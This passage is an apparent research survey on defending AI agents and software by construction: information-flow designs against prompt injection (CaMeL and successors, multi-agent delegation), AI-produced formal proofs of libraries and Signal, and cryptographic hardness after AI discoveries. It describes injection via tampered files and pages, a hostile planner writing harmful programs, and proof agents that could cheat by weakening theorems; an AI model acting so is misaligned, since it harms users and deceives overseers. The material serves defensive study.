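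Planning is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans had about 40 branches each, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models working without the restriction. A misleading page can't add a new branch, but it can influence which existing branch the agent takes. Labels help less here because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

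### A machine-checked successor

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels catch every flow of information, and they miss some. Garby, Gordon and Sands point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. Someone who knows the program can learn just as much from the unchanged variable.

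They designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that this can't happen in it. Their theorem is a form of *noninterference*, which means that if two runs differ only in their secrets, an observer who sees only public results can't tell them apart, except possibly by whether the program finishes. Because language models answer partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of results rather than single results. It also covers programs that an AI writes while the agent is running. The proved program is the one that calls the language model, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from it.

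Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times, and did the same with CaMeL. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the model:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without its policy checks | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| CaMeL with its policy checks | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | 2 of 432 | 75% |

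Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so the table leaves them out. With so few tasks, the difference between 67% and 75% could easily be chance, but the fall to 37.5% is large and also appeared with a second model.

The new agent avoids that fall partly through *endorsement*, which lets the planner decide in advance to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" needs something like this, because the amount and the payee have to come from the file. Both successful attacks were on a task of this kind, where the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and an attacker had changed the file. CaMeL's own evaluation also encountered this case, which its threat model excludes. It's hard to see how a label could prevent such an attack, since the user has let whoever writes the file choose the amount and the payee.

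Across three models, these were the only two successes in 1,296 attacked runs. Without endorsement, the agent also blocked this attack, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks. Its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Both reduced rates are still above CaMeL's 37.5% with policy checks, so endorsement explains only part of the gap. The new agent also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain more of the gap. Endorsement doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, which Garby and colleagues prove separately.

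All of this matters less if the planner is the adversary. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest and that the planner tries to carry it out. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program, leaving only the policy checks to stop it. Garby and colleagues' theorem covers a hostile planner, provided the planner can't endorse any data and people have put correct checks on every sensitive tool. Under those conditions, the guarantee is close to Moon and Varshney's because it depends on the tools, not on the AI's intentions. A planner that can endorse data without restriction can get untrusted data past the checks.

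### Agents that call other agents

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. A CaMeL agent treats whatever its user tells it as trustworthy. When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent is the second's "user", and it may be passing on text from a web page. Text that the first agent handled as untrusted data then reaches the second as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, every system that delegates tasks this way has this weakness if it has at least two agents and one source of untrusted data.

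Their repair gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. But attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded even with no protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may mean the benchmark's attacks are too weak, because attacks in other tests have worked on every frontier model tried. The reason to expect the repair to withstand better attacks is that it separates the channels, which requires the interpreter to track data correctly. Their interpreter extends CaMeL's, so it inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found.

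### Harms that a boundary can and can't stop

The verified layer can apply only rules about actions, their details, their effects and the recorded state. Moon and Varshney call a harm *boundary-enforceable* if people can state it in those terms. Examples include connecting to a forbidden network address, making a payment, deleting a file and tampering with a monitoring system. The layer can enforce "never delete anything outside this folder" without any information about the AI's reason for a deletion.

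These guarantees don't cover deception or bad advice, because whether a message is true or wise depends on what it means. A layer can limit who receives the AI's emails, how many it sends and what it attaches, but it can't distinguish an honest email from a dishonest one to the same person. Even an AI with no tools can recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, and the reader may act on it. Moon and Varshney leave these harms to other methods, such as training.

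This also means the guarantee is independent of the AI's intelligence only in a limited sense. A smarter AI can't do anything the layer forbids, but it may find much more harmful ways to use what the layer permits. An agent that can spend 100 a day and send emails to strangers is fairly harmless if it is stupid, but if it is far better than any human at persuading people, its owner should probably worry more about the emails than the spending.

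Designers can reduce this risk by narrowing what the AI may say. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a model reads an untrusted email and may reply only with a category from a fixed list. With *n* categories, whoever wrote the email can pass on at most log₂ *n* bits through the reply, or three bits if there are eight categories. That is too little to carry a persuasive argument or a stolen document. But the restriction also rules out most of what people want from an advanced AI, and even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is wrong, for example about whether a drug is safe.

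## What proofs of large programs have achieved

The framework that Moon and Varshney verified was about a hundred lines long. It ran on an operating system, and most useful agents also depend on libraries that open files or encrypt messages. A flaw in any of these could let an attacker bypass a verified boundary. Defence by construction is therefore practical only if people can verify ordinary software, which is much larger and rarely written with proofs in mind.

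### Two programs that took years

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps programs apart. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, needed about 200,000 lines of it, or 23 for every line of C. It took them about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Testing and everyday use had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof turned up another 144.

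CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. It comes with a proof that, for most of the C language, the translated program behaves as the source code allows. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines and took roughly three person-years. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in every one. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. After these were repaired, about six processor-years of testing found no more wrong translations.

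This is good evidence that proofs keep bugs out of real software. But few companies would spend 20 person-years on 8,700 lines, and for most of the next 15 years formal verification remained a method for small, critical programs.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

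They started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watch for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests continuously on open-source software. Each test has an *entry point*, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to part of the library being tested. For an image library, it might try to open the bytes as a picture.

Whoever writes such a test believes that the program should never crash, whatever the bytes are. Testing can only sample this claim, but people can also state it as a theorem about the compiled program. If B is the program and *x* the input, the theorem is roughly:

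∀*x* (size(*x*) < 64 MB → B exits normally on *x*)

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. An *assertion* is a line in which the programmer states something that should be true at that point. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, the theorem also proves that the two match. If the test contains no assertions, an image library that always returned the wrong picture could still satisfy the theorem.

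Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but this isn't necessary if the kernel is sound.

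Fuzz tests were a sensible place to start because they already existed, so nobody had to write a specification for each library. They also target memory errors, which are very common among the flaws that AI finds, and the proofs rule out these errors in the code that each entry point reaches. A fuzz test wouldn't include, for example, a rule about which hospital staff may see a patient's records.

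### When a proof fails

A proof attempt can fail because the program is wrong, and then it often points to the mistake.

Suppose a program reads a length *n* from a file, reserves *n* + 1 bytes to leave room for an end marker, and copies text into the reserved space. To prove there is no memory error, Claude would have to show that every byte lands inside that space. This requires *n* + 1 to be greater than *n*, which in 64-bit arithmetic is true for every value except one. At *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wraps round to zero, so the program reserves nothing and the first byte it copies lands in memory that belongs to something else. Claude can't complete the proof because of this value, which is the input an attacker would want.

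Random testing at a million inputs a second would take about 585,000 years, on average, to hit that value. Fuzzing tools deliberately try extreme numbers, so they would probably catch this bug, but they are much less likely to catch one that depends on an unusual combination of several fields.

Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude also patched bugs. If Claude had to change a program before it could prove the theorem, the theorem applies to the changed version. The library's users benefit from the proof's guarantee only once its maintainers adopt the change, and the backlog of Glasswing reports suggests that this can take months.

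Claude found no proof for some other programs. These may contain bugs, or they may be correct but hard to prove correct. Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that other people can try to find proofs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

### The computer in the theorem

All of these theorems are about a model of a computer. In the model, each program is a single file that includes all its library code, runs as a single thread (one instruction after another), and has a fixed amount of memory. Programs run under a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, which has a fairly simple set of instructions.

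Most people's computers differ from the one assumed in the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. They also usually combine them with glibc, a larger and more complicated standard library than the musl library used in the proofs.

Many bugs are in the source code and would show up on any chip, so the proofs are still strong evidence for someone with an ordinary laptop. But they are not proofs about the program on that laptop. A clever attacker who had read them would concentrate on what the model leaves out, such as the different C library or interactions between threads.

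In mid-September 2026, Leip's company Zellic and its partner V12 began working on x86, which is much harder than RISC-V. Before reaching its own code, a plain C program with glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. The musl routine for comparing two strings compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps, while the glibc routine that Zellic and V12 had to handle has 316 instructions with 45 jumps.

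A proof completed by the end of October covers every run of one x86 program with glibc, from launch to exit. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. The theorem assumes a specific processor and assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during startup, provided it has done nothing forbidden before the crash.

Both projects prove properties of the compiled file, not the source code. This makes the proofs longer, but nobody has to trust or verify the compiler. It also allows one description of the processor to be used for programs in any language.

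### Signal's encryption

A program that never crashes can still leak its users' secrets. Google DeepMind tried to prove a more ambitious property of the messaging app Signal, which encrypts messages with a library called libsignal.

Signal keeps changing its keys. In a simplified version, both phones compute the next key from the current one with a one-way function H and then delete the current one:

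*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

A thief who copies *k*₅ can compute *k*₆ and later keys, but can't work backwards to *k*₄, so earlier messages stay private. Cryptographers call this *forward secrecy*. The phones can also shut the thief out again by mixing a fresh secret *r* into a later key, for example *k*₇ = H(*k*₆, *r*), which the thief can't compute without *r*. This recovery is called *post-compromise security*.

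These guarantees depend on the program as well as the protocol. A program could compute *k*₇ correctly but keep encrypting with *k*₆. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes its proofs as the first to connect protocol guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They cover Signal's handshake, PQXDH, in which two phones agree on their first shared key, and the Triple Ratchet, which produces the later ones. The proofs establish that the handshake is secret, that the people in a conversation are who they appear to be, and that the conversation has forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

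One AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. An agent that got stuck therefore couldn't succeed by weakening the theorem, the kind of cheating that Lwin had to guard against.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million", so the length of a proof is evidently a loose measure. The roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust are more important. They contain the specifications and a description of how a 64-bit ARM processor carries out instructions. There is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, and together the trusted lines are three times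 the length of seL4's C code. A mistake in them could make a theorem weaker than it looks. The description of the processor can be reused, so the next program should need fewer new trusted lines.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs are about a small command-line program linked to libsignal. The program sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover the whole of libsignal, and they exclude key generation. That omission matters because an attacker who could predict the keys would not need to break anything else.

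To check the theorems, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. Each time, they obtained a machine-checked proof that the altered program violates one of the security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only show that the agents weren't good enough. But the team tested only two bugs, both already known, so the exercise gives little idea of how many unknown bugs the specifications would miss.

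### Symbolic and computational proofs

Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof, which make different assumptions about the attacker.

A *symbolic proof* treats the cryptography as perfect. It represents an encrypted message as an expression such as enc(*m*, *k*). The attacker can intercept, copy and combine these expressions, but needs the key *k* to recover *m*. The proof shows that no sequence of permitted moves, however long or ingenious, reveals the secret. This catches mistakes in how a program uses encryption, such as sending a key unencrypted, but not weaknesses in the encryption itself.

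A *computational proof* treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any algorithm with limited running time. Such an attacker might guess a key correctly, so the proof can only limit the probability of success. It does this by showing how to convert any attack on the protocol into an attack on one of the cryptographic methods underneath. In a simple case with three methods, the result is:

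P(protocol broken) ≤ P(method 1 broken) + P(method 2 broken) + P(method 3 broken)

If nobody has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking any one of the methods, nobody has more than a three-in-a-billion chance of breaking the protocol. Real bounds usually have extra terms that grow with the number of conversations.

The computational proofs for Signal cover message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy, and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from someone who records it today and attacks it later with a quantum computer. This quantum guarantee is narrower, and it assumes that the quantum-resistant methods are strong. A superintelligent adversary might well attack those methods directly, and neither kind of proof establishes how hard that would be.

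### Which properties of which system

Keles thinks people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties and the system. DeepMind has proved certain secrecy and authentication properties of a test program that contains part of Signal's library, compiled for one kind of processor, but by this rule nobody has verified Signal itself.

Keles has a good reason to be this precise. When verified systems were rare, people could call seL4 "formally verified" and assume that the theorem was worth proving, because researchers had staked their reputations on it. Other experts reviewed the work and built on it for years, yet seL4 and CompCert still turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Most of the new proofs will get far less scrutiny. For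 example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime it runs on.

Keles also argues that testing is easier for people to check than proof is. A person can read and reproduce a bug report, but few people can judge the definitions and models a proof depends on. That is true, and a reason to keep testing verified systems, though tests can't show that no attack exists.

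Some software may never have a useful specification. Keles compares a program's database to a car's engine and its user interface to the seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. Much of the software that an attacker has to get through is more like the engine, and so easier to specify.

### The work that remains for people

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They start from a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise some of Anthropic's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find more, but they don't think it shows the code is correct,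 because Claude wrote the model and the specification as well as the proof.

An AI's model of a program can be wrong in ways that no proof checker would detect. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, specifications in this test scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

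The theorem can be wrong too. Another of their examples starts from the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). An AI translated this into Lean and made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true and Lean will accept a proof of the translation. In a separate study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

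Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of these problems. Their proofs are about the compiled program, so they didn't rely on an AI's summary of it, and existing tests defined what the program was supposed to do. But this approach can prove only properties that somebody has already written a test for, and "doesn't crash" is the most basic of them. DeepMind wanted to prove that messages stay private, which required people to guide and approve the specifications. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review more closely.

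### How far the cost has fallen

| Project | What the proof covers | Length of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification says | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert (2009) | a compiler translates most of C correctly | about 42,000 lines, including the compiler | about 3 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash on inputs under 64 MB | about 180 million lines | a few weeks |
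| AlphaProof Code (2026) | security properties of a test program that uses libsignal | about 6.5 million lines | four weeks |

The last column mixes two units, since the older figures measure labour and the newer ones measure calendar time. Anthropic's post has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for six weeks, that would be about 1.7 person-years. The same calculation for DeepMind's nine authors and four weeks gives 0.7. These are rough guesses that leave out earlier work on tools, as well as computing, which may have been a large part of the cost.

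The proofs also establish different properties. Proving that a kernel does exactly what it should is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash, so the table doesn't show that AI could now redo seL4 in a month. Even so, a method that used to take years for one small program now takes weeks for more than a hundred libraries.

Companies have also started to use verified code in their products. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the language Rust. A tool translates the ordinary Rust code into Lean for verification, and the proofs adapt as engineers optimise the code for new chips. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," says Son Ho, who works on the project. Verified code can also be fast. Amazon's cloud business uses a verified program called SampCert to add the random noise that protects people's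 privacy in shared data, and for one common type of noise it runs more than twice as fast as a well-known alternative.

Reducing the work a proof takes matters even more after the first release, because a proof about a compiled file applies only to that exact file, and each update produces a new one. If every update needed another year of expert work, people would either stop updating the program or stop proving things about it.

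None of these projects covers a whole deployed system. Somebody who controls a phone can read messages on its screen, however well libsignal encrypts them. To extend the guarantees to the whole phone, people would have to verify its other parts and prove that each part behaves as the proofs about the other parts assume. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs, for example, assume that Linux behaves as their model describes. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and it runs many threads at once, which both the RISC-V and the x86 models leave out.

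## When security rests on unsolved mathematics

The proofs about Signal don't show that the mathematical problems behind its encryption are hard. Nobody has proved this for any encryption that websites or messaging apps commonly use. So defence by construction usually still contains a contest, which the attacker wins by finding a fast way to solve a problem that mathematicians believe can't be solved quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

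The attacker may have no way to win this contest, because even a superintelligence can't find a fast solution to a problem that has none. But the defender doesn't know whether a fast solution exists, and if one does, a good enough mathematician might find it.

### What a guarantee can depend on

An *unconditional* guarantee provides information-theoretic security, so no mathematical discovery can break it. A guarantee *conditional on hardness* assumes that a particular computational problem is too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. Online banking, software updates and messaging apps all rely on this second kind.

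A guarantee *conditional on physics* holds only if nature behaves as physicists think it does. In quantum key distribution, for example, two people exchange a key using very faint pulses of light. An eavesdropper who measures the pulses disturbs them, and the two people can detect the disturbance. Even a very intelligent attacker can't change quantum mechanics, but it may notice that the equipment doesn't match the theory.

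Even "unconditional" covers only computing and mathematics. People still have to choose their keys at random and keep them secret.

### The one-time pad

A *one-time pad* is a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. The receiver subtracts the key to recover the message.

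Suppose the message is YES and the key is QMB. Y + Q is 24 + 16 = 40, which becomes 14, or O. The other letters become Q and T, so an eavesdropper sees OQT. But other keys turn other messages into the same text:

| Message | Key | What the eavesdropper sees |
|---|---|---|
| YES | QMB | OQT |
| NAY | BQV | OQT |
| CAT | MQA | OQT |

For every three-letter message there is exactly one key that produces OQT. The sender chose the key at random from 26³ = 17,576 possibilities, so the chance of producing OQT was 1/17,576 whatever the message was. Let P(*m*) be the probability that the eavesdropper gave to message *m* beforehand, and let *c* be the text they see. By Bayes' theorem,

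P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × (1/17,576) ÷ (1/17,576) = P(*m*)

The divisor is the overall chance of seeing *c*, which is also 1/17,576. If all 17,576 messages were equally likely before, they still are. An eavesdropper who was 90% sure of YES is still 90% sure. Intelligence doesn't help, because trying every key produces a list of every three-letter message with nothing to mark the right one. The mathematician Claude Shannon published the general result in 1949.

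Shannon also showed that the long key is unavoidable. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext (the encrypted text) to one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, the ciphertext rules out some messages. A terabyte of random key would cover about 93 days of continuous video at one megabit a second, after which more key would have to be delivered. A group of a thousand people needs 499,500 separate pads if every pair is to talk privately.

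Mistakes in handling the key can also expose messages. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other. This cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. The pad doesn't reveal tampering either. An attacker who knows that the message is YES can change the ciphertext from OQT to DMZ, which the receiver will decrypt as NAY. Unconditional methods for detecting such changes exist, but they use up more shared key.

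### Secret sharing

Another unconditional tool protects a secret from the people who store it. With a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the owner can split a secret among three people so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing.

Suppose the secret is 7, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The three people receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 6 and 0. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. The first person alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so each secret is as likely as it was before that person received the value.

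To get the secret, a superintelligent adversary would have to reach two of the three people or break into the places where they keep their shares. Better mathematics wouldn't help. The drawback is the storage it takes, since each share has to be as long as the secret.

### Security reductions

Neither tool helps strangers, such as a shop and a first-time visitor to its website, who haven't met to exchange a pad. Public-key encryption solves this by letting the shop publish one key for encrypting and keep a private key for decrypting. But its security can't be unconditional, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible private key until one matched the public key.

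At best, designers can usually offer a *security reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem people believe is hard. An encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979 has a short one. The owner multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N.

Anyone with a machine that breaks this scheme by finding square roots can use it to factor N. Suppose N = 77. They pick 10, whose square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and give the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing in the input shows which one they picked, so half the time the machine returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, for example, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77, which gives 77 = 7 × 11. If it returns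 10 or 67, they pick another number and try again.

If there is no fast way to factor, there is no fast way to recover random messages encrypted with Rabin's scheme, even by methods nobody has imagined. This is why cryptographers value reductions so much. But Hurst points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that how hard the underlying problem is remains an open question. RSA, a more widely used relative of Rabin's scheme, doesn't even have this proof. Steven Bellovin writes only that RSA is "probably" based on the difficulty of factoring, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

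### Guessing a 128-bit key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The figure is correct but answers a narrow question, because it assumes that the attacker has to guess. At the same speed, a mathematical shortcut that needed only 2⁶⁴ steps would take 18 seconds. Extra computers can't make up a gap that large, but a new idea could.

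Standard security estimates already account for some shortcuts. In *elliptic-curve cryptography*, the private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. A 256-bit curve has about 2²⁵⁶ possible private keys, but the best published general attack needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps. Designers chose 256 bits with that attack in mind and left no margin for a much better one.

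### Hard problems that AI made easier

The main evidence that a problem is hard is that good mathematicians have failed to find a fast way to solve it. In October 2026 that kind of evidence became weaker. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had barely improved on it. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps with the standard method. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents, 2 and 3.

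In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the running-time exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

The savings are tiny in practice. For a list of a trillion numbers,

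*n*^1.9992 ÷ *n*² = (10¹²)^(−0.0008) ≈ 0.98

so the new method saves about 2%. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Even this ignores constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". A refuted assumption therefore doesn't have to mean a broken system, and in this case no deployed encryption relied on either assumption anyway.

The way the assumptions fell is more worrying. Researchers had spent years proving reductions between these problems and others, each showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. They took these reductions as evidence that all the problems were hard. But when Claude's algorithm sped up one obscure problem about triangles in networks, the same reductions gave faster methods for dozens of others. Cryptographers also like to base many schemes on a few well-studied problems, so one discovery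 could break many schemes at once.

Another assumption is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released two disproofs of it soon afterwards, in October and November. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and they don't factor numbers.

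### Attacks on codes

AI has also attacked cryptography directly, mostly with modest results. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the attack halves the effective key size. By the operation count in HAWK's specification, the work needed to recover a HAWK-512 key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ operations. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, that would still take about ten million years, though this is far less than HAWK's designers had claimed. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version scrambles the data seven times, while the real cipher does so at least ten times.

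In September, Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, though Scientific American notes that keys in use are much larger. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the work took ten days and about 30 processor-years of computing. The result came from good engineering rather than a new shortcut for factoring. By the usual formula for the best known factoring method, a 2048-bit key would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, so a million such processors would need about a million years.

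In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with less computation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computation and four billion queries for a single forgery. If those queries have to go to the device that holds the key, the attack would take 46 days at a thousand signatures a second, and the device's owner could stop it by limiting requests.

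### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, and *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) reports that some experts think a code-breaking machine should be possible by around 2029. But this time the NSA also cited AI companies' disclosures of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

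Neither the government nor the companies have named the weakened methods, and the public evidence doesn't settle which they are. Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for those curves in their systems, but still allows a larger curve and RSA as stopgaps. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's 2025 guidance already preferred the same stopgaps. Bellovin takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

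The practical danger is also unclear. The NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda thinks this wording could describe an attack that works but costs too much for most attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't publishing their methods, but they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended, which suggests that they take the danger seriously.

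According to the same statement, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. The main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic had published four papers on lattices. One contains a new quantum attack on the standards, but a panel of cryptographers estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and the other three support the security of lattice methods (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

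### P versus NP

The largest open question behind this kind of security, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still unresolved in early December 2026. A proof that some public-key scheme is secure without any hardness assumption would also prove that P and NP differ, which helps explain why nobody has found one.

A proof that P and NP differ would not prove that encryption is secure. It would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, while encryption needs a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Nor has anyone shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP. If P and NP are equal, the algorithms that are fast in theory might still be too slow to use. If they were practical, they would break every scheme whose security depends on a problem being hard, but not the one-time pad.

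In a less drastic possibility, which cryptographers call Minicrypt after a classification by Russell Impagliazzo, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. People could still hash passwords, sign documents and encrypt with a short shared key, but strangers would have no safe way to agree on that key. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while people are still choosing new standards. He makes exceptions for Minicrypt and for a collapse of all the hard problems.

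### Building for assumptions that may fail

Designers can start by relying on fewer assumptions. The security of one post-quantum signature standard depends only on a hash function, not on lattices or elliptic curves. Its signatures are at least about eight kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the extra size hardly matters for something like a monthly software update.

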